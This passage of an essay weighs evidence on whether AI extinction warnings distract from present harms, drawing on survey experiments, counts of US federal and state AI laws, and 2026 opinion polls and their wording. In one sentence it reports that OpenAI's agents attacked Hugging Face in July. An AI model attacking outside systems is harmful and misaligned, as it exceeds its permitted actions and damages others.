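The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about 6 or 7% of the five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. The main exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. That fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, or less than 2% of the scale. The published p-values from the third experiment alone suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its ten-point scales.

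Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. This is unsurprising, since those harms are already happening. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because a catastrophe would be expected to have the greater impact. Some participants may have rated how serious each risk seemed in general, without imagining that the catastrophe had actually happened.

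These questions measure beliefs about AI, not attention. Someone may still believe that AI discriminates against job applicants but spend their time reading about superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi also measured outcomes closer to priorities, such as rankings and whether people signed a petition, but their article concentrates on the three questions above. They tested only one set of headlines and measured the effect immediately after people had read them. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful summary than the title of the Hoes and Gilardi article.

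### Do worries about AI rise together?

One explanation for the Zurich result is that worries about AI reinforce one another. Someone who learns a new reason to distrust AI may become more suspicious of it generally, and so worry more about discrimination as well as extinction.

People who have one worry about AI tend to have others. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, asked about eight worries, including losing a job to AI, having a robot recommend cancer treatment, and robots becoming conscious. The answers were consistent enough to combine into one scale, with a reliability score of 0.87. For eight questions, that score implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

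But this doesn't show that increasing one worry increases another, because some people may be more anxious about technology than others. The Zurich data also suggest that fears of catastrophe and of present harms are partly separate. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that vary together, put them in different groups.

The experiments are a better test of the idea, and they support it weakly. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms about two thirds as much as their ratings of its capability to cause catastrophe. In the third, it raised them about half as much on the same scale, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, though several come from the same people. However, the Doomsday packet that Hou and colleagues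 tested made readers more negative about AI's effect on society but apparently did not change how much they expected AI to replace workers.

Worries about AI therefore seem to reinforce one another a little, though not in every case. The distraction hypothesis assumes that they compete, but there is even less evidence for that.

### Space in the news

Newspapers have limited space, so an article about extinction could displace one about wrongful arrests involving AI, but it could equally displace one on an unrelated subject, such as house prices. Readers who become interested in AI may also want more articles about both extinction and wrongful arrests.

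Until at least late 2024, extinction received too little coverage to displace much coverage of present harms. Existential risk accounted for about 3.5% of the mentions of AI risks that Allaham and colleagues counted. Even if every one of those had replaced a mention of a present harm, other risks would have received only about 4% more mentions without them.

This calculation counts a front-page story and a short item equally, and it does not cover September 2026, when extinction briefly received widespread coverage. Researchers could check whether the same newspapers published fewer articles about discrimination, deepfakes or surveillance that month than in the weeks before.

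### Lawmakers' time and money

U.S. federal documents about AI do not focus mainly on rogue AI, which suggests that extinction warnings have not captured lawmakers' attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document described detailed measures against them. Eight of the 24 risks are listed below.

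| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

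AI pursuing its own goals is the central danger in most extinction warnings, but it appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. However, dangerous capabilities and weapons, which also feature in warnings of catastrophe, both appear more often than discrimination. The numbers are approximate, and MIT, whose researchers developed the classification, warns that the model tends to overestimate coverage.

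State governments have paid even less attention to rogue AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, whereas 61% discussed discrimination and 44% discussed inequality or worse jobs.

State laws follow a similar pattern. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 144 new AI laws in 2025, 67 of them restricting deepfakes, in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, found that a fifth of the year's bills concerned governments' own use of AI, and that the other leading subjects were consumer protection, labelling, child safety and biometrics. However, California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced models, and Illinois became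 the third state to do so in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Counts of laws are also a crude measure of effort, because one disputed safety bill may take more of a legislature's time than ten uncontroversial laws against deepfakes.

State legislators have retreated from one important present harm, discrimination by algorithms. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against it, and Colorado greatly weakened a law it had passed in 2024. This decline is consistent with the distraction hypothesis, but the subjects that grew in 2026 were mostly other present harms. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products and 28 on data centres. Brennen suggests that federal pressure influenced these choices, because President Trump's order against state AI laws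 made exceptions for child safety and data centres. If legislators were distracted from discrimination, the White House and other present harms were probably more responsible than concern about extinction.

There is less evidence about whether the warnings diverted money. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Funding for this work clearly continued, but these groups might have received even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

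### The critics' best reply

People who believe in the distraction hypothesis can accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found. The hypothesis was mostly a complaint about who sets the agenda, who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts, which a survey of individuals cannot test. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats their findings as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the effects on institutions as an open question.

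Some evidence from Britain supports the critics. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were on subjects related to catastrophe. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. But its stated priorities were crime and national security, including weapons and cyberattacks, which matter for many reasons besides extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee resisted the emphasis on catastrophe, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers.

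The critics are also right that industry has heavily influenced early debates. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that witnesses came overwhelmingly from technology companies. (The paper's figures are inconsistent, giving ten of sixteen participants in one place and 21 witnesses in another.) But Leach mainly blames talk of AI's benefits, such as cures for cancer, for sidelining present harms. Witnesses and senators also treated AI as inevitable and as a contest with China. This suggests that optimism may distract lawmakers at least as much as fear does.

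Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the institutional argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI, all of which distracts from present harms. They find little evidence for most of these steps. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better than talk of existential risk does, and point out that in 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check the examples.

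They also acknowledge that some remedies compete. Removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination but might do nothing to stop a superintelligence from pursuing its own goals. Other remedies help with both problems. Gebru and her colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated media, even though they thought its account of the danger was wrong.

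Arvind Narayanan changed his mind about the whole hypothesis. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. When the Zurich article appeared, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had thought so for more than a year. He did not think the fear about institutions had come true either, because campaigners on each side had often benefited from the other's work even though they were unwilling to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he remains sceptical of extinction warnings and has no obvious reason to defend them.

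### How to test the claim about institutions

Better evidence would come from counting bills, hearings, staff and budgets by type of harm over several years, though the counts would need careful interpretation. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI in one year, eight of them about present harms. After a famous warning, it holds fifteen, nine about present harms and six about catastrophe. The share devoted to present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number has risen. Whether the warning distracted the committee depends on how many hearings on present harms it would have held without it.

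An experiment could estimate that. As in the earlier test of warnings about fact-checkers, researchers could randomly assign state legislators to receive a briefing on extinction, a briefing on discrimination or no briefing, and then count the bills each group sponsored over the next year. If legislators briefed on extinction sponsored fewer bills on discrimination than those who received no briefing, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.

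Such a test has become more necessary since September 2026. The counts of documents and laws all end before then, so they miss the latest proposals in Congress on frontier AI. Congress passes few laws on technology, so competition for its time is more plausible there than in state legislatures, which together pass more than a hundred AI laws a year.

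## What opinion polls show and how question wording shapes the answer

In September and October 2026, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether AI might wipe out humanity. The share who seemed to fear this ranged from a third to almost three quarters. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded, so a single figure quoted without its question can make the public look either calm or very afraid.

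### One poll, two headlines

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Participants chose among five descriptions of the risk that AI will destroy humanity, or said they didn't know. The Russian news agency Interfax reported the full results.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
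| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

Politico added up the first three rows and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The last four rows also add up to 63%, so an editor who wanted the opposite headline could have correctly written that 63% of Americans did not call the risk significant.

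Both totals include the 26% who chose "moderate", and nobody knows what they meant by it. A 5% chance that everyone dies is a low probability but an enormous risk, so one person might call it moderate and another significant. Excluding the people who didn't know raises both totals, to 74% for moderate or higher and 56% for moderate or lower.

Politico's word "could" is also imprecise, because people who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity. Counting them would raise the figure to 78%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, claimed much more than the data supported. Public First did not measure terror, and one poll can't show a change over time. When YouGov (2026) let people choose any words that described their feelings about AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 23% picked "scared". That was in the spring, so more people may have been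 scared by September.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian-language outlet, between 55% and 65% of people in each of these countries and the United States saw at least a moderate risk. Americans were near the top of that range, and 17% of them thought destruction almost certain, compared with 12% across all six countries. Fear of AI is therefore not limited to the United States, although most of the famous warnings came from there.

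Support for a pause in developing more powerful AI ranged from 45% to 51%, and support for continuing from 31% to 40%. Public First included a reason in each answer, so choosing a pause also meant agreeing that AI is already advanced enough, and choosing to continue meant agreeing that more powerful AI would bring major benefits. Someone who wanted a pause but thought today's AI was far from good enough had no suitable answer.

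### Concern, risk and likelihood

Other pollsters asked about extinction in different ways. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents one by the magazine The Argument.

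| Pollster | Date | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk; 37% a significant risk or near certainty |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 45% very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" |
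| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | 27% think extinction because of AI is likely |

Questions about concern tend to produce high figures because people can be concerned about something they think is improbable. Parents, for example, worry about kidnapping although they know it is rare. Answers reflect both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad it would be, and few outcomes would be worse than extinction.

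The figures were lower and closer together for stronger answers. About a third chose "high risk" in the Ipsos poll, and slightly more chose "significant" or "almost certain" in Public First's. The two firms recruit participants differently, so their rough agreement is probably the best guide to how many Americans take the possibility of extinction seriously.

Results also vary when polls ask about likelihood. A YouGov question of this kind produced 53% in October 2025, about twice The Argument's figure. Such results may vary partly because many people will call almost any disaster "somewhat likely". When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Some of the 44% were probably expressing a general sense that the world is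 dangerous.

People's answers also aren't always logically consistent. In another YouGov survey, in March 2026, 41% of people were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would do so. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so the first figure should be higher than the second. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a named danger may also be easier to imagine than an unnamed one.

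Polls by campaigners need particularly careful interpretation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants superintelligence prohibited, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easy to agree with, since someone who thinks companies will use proper safeguards can agree and still expect no harm.

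One study seems to contradict all these polls. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes how the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans recruited through Prolific. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". But the survey took place in June 2023, almost three years before the headline appeared. About half the participants had also just chatted with a chatbot for at least ten minutes, which could have made AI seem less threatening.

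The result is close to those of other surveys from the period. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, also less than a majority. The study is reasonable evidence that apocalyptic views were not the norm in mid-2023, but weak evidence about views in 2026.

### Five questions about speed

Questions about the pace of AI show the effect of wording more clearly, because pollsters asked several such questions within three weeks. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five polls. The table is ordered by the share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

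| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Participants | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Right or current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, continue or speed up? The first two options added "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% |
| The Economist and YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 21% |
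| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 27% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 33% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 37% |

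Quinnipiac and CBS News polls taken about a week apart both asked what companies should do about AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". Quinnipiac offered a temporary stop with a sensible purpose, while the CBS option sounded permanent. Quinnipiac also asked about "powerful AI systems" rather than AI research in general, which includes work on medicines and weather forecasts.

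The Economist's question mentions only "too quickly" and "too slowly", although people could also answer that the pace was about right. More people chose that middle option when AP-NORC and Fox News mentioned it in their questions about the pace. But AP-NORC surveyed all adults rather than registered voters, and Fox News asked in January, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

An opinion about the pace of AI is also different from support for a policy. Some people may think AI is moving too fast but still want American companies to keep developing it because of China. They would raise the figures in The Economist's poll but not in the CBS poll. In the Public First survey, nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States must not fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

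Quinnipiac's question about priorities gave a very different impression in September, when 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% preferred innovation. The word "innovation" doesn't remind people that a rival country might win. In another result, 91% said it was important to set up guardrails for AI. This is even less useful to politicians, because few people oppose guardrails until somebody specifies what they are and what the trade-offs would be.

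Despite these differences, at least 55% of people in each of the five polls wanted AI development to slow down or thought it was moving too fast, and no more than 8% wanted it to speed up. The wording affects the size of the majority but not which side it is on.

### Did the September warnings change opinion?

To find out whether the warnings changed people's minds, pollsters would have to ask the same question in the same words shortly before and after them. Our World in Data points out that such polls are rare because most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only one moment.

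YouGov's question about "the end of the human race on Earth" is the best available. YouGov asked it of 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and of 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two results for 2025.

| | April 2023 | November 2023 | Late 2024 | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
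| Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |

When two polls each have a margin of error of 4 points, the margin for the difference between them is about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The rise from 36% to 45% is therefore probably real, but the change from 43% to 45% could easily be due to chance. The surveys also differ in length, and in 2026 the question came after a long list of other dangers, such as deepfakes and surveillance, which may have made people more worried.

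The Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement at the end of May 2023, between the first two surveys in the series. Concern was slightly lower six months after the statement than before it, and lower still a year later. The statement did not produce a lasting rise in public concern, whatever its effect on the debate among experts and politicians. Opinion may have changed more in Britain, where YouGov (2023) found a 10-point increase in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, but people were also discovering ChatGPT during that period.

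The evidence for September 2026 is less clear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023. The share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This comparison covers three years, so much of the rise among liberals may have come before Coxon's post. Even a comparison with spring 2026 could not isolate the effect of the warnings, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

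Two questions about AI in general show no increase in concern. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September and got 53%. Given the two polls' combined margins of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. In May, The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), the same share as in October, though the October figure covers only registered voters.

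These questions may not measure what the warnings changed, because a person can become more afraid of extinction without expecting a chatbot to do more harm in daily life. YouGov did report growing worry after the warnings, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

But attitudes to AI were already getting worse before September. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes, especially those of young adults, had worsened after two years of improvement. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited. Worry might therefore have kept rising after September without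 any new warning. No published series seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after the resignation, so nobody can yet say how much the warnings changed opinion.

### A growing gap between the parties

Americans' fear of AI used to depend much less on their politics. In YouGov's 2023 figures, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity. As late as October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a research group, found that political views had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

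In The Economist's polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast grew from 9 points in May 2026 (77% and 68%) to 23 points in October (82% and 59%). The switch to registered voters may explain some of this, since they tend to be more partisan than other adults. But Republicans may also have become less worried about the pace because some followed President Trump, who called the danger a hoax in September. Democratic politicians' attacks on his resistance to regulation could have influenced their own voters too.

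The size of the gap depends on the question, too.

| Subject | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Public First, by 2024 vote) | About 70% | 61% | About 9 points |
| High risk of human extinction (Ipsos) | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (The Economist and YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
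| Companies should slow down or stop (CBS News and YouGov) | 68% | 41% | 27 points |

Voters on the left and right differed most on what companies should do. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an article on a conservative site, 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted a pause. Many Republicans apparently see some danger but don't want companies to slow down, perhaps because they distrust regulators or worry more about China.

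Supporters of both parties still agree on some aims. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most adults (67%) disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, although few thought either party would handle it better.

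### Worried, but about other things first

These results don't measure how much AI matters to people compared with other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as less of a problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet about 60% of people in this and other surveys said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

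A year later, 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought that AI would probably make humanity extinct, but just 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. The poll found that 25% of voters expected extinction but did not list AI.

That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. Between 5% and 6% of the other 73% of voters listed AI (about 4% of all voters). These rates are approximate because the published figures are rounded. Still, people who expected AI to wipe out humanity were apparently hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue.

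Some of these respondents may have given an answer about extinction without believing it. Others may believe it but think that no politician can help, or that the danger is far off and this month's rent is more urgent. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it affect their own lives, after which opinion can change fast. He compares this to abortion, an issue on which Republicans lost far more support after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* than earlier polls had suggested.

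It isn't known whether AI has become more salient since the warnings. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show a trend between 2025 and 2026, and no poll since September seems to have repeated either ranking. Eight in 10 respondents want the government to keep AI under human control, but that result doesn't measure salience. A salience question forces people to choose, while these respondents rated each aim separately and could call all of them important.

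Data centres may be an exception, because they affect people where they live. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. A candidate could win votes on that issue without mentioning superintelligence.

### Little trust in the people building AI

In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The two answers are consistent, because people who don't trust a company have good reason to want outside checks on its work.

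In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of respondents trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Using AI more does not seem to have made people trust it more, though the newest users may have been more sceptical than the early ones.

Distrust of company leaders' motives could lead people to discount both Dario Amodei's warning about superintelligence and Jensen Huang's assurance that the alarm is exaggerated. But it probably weakens the optimistic message more, because the promise that people will keep AI under control depends on trusting whoever controls it. Someone who thinks the companies are careless or greedy also has one more reason to believe that their technology could get out of hand.

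Quinnipiac also found that Americans worried much more about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans, and the AI Impacts polls had a similar result. Much of what pollsters record as fear of AI may therefore be fear of the people who own it or might misuse it.
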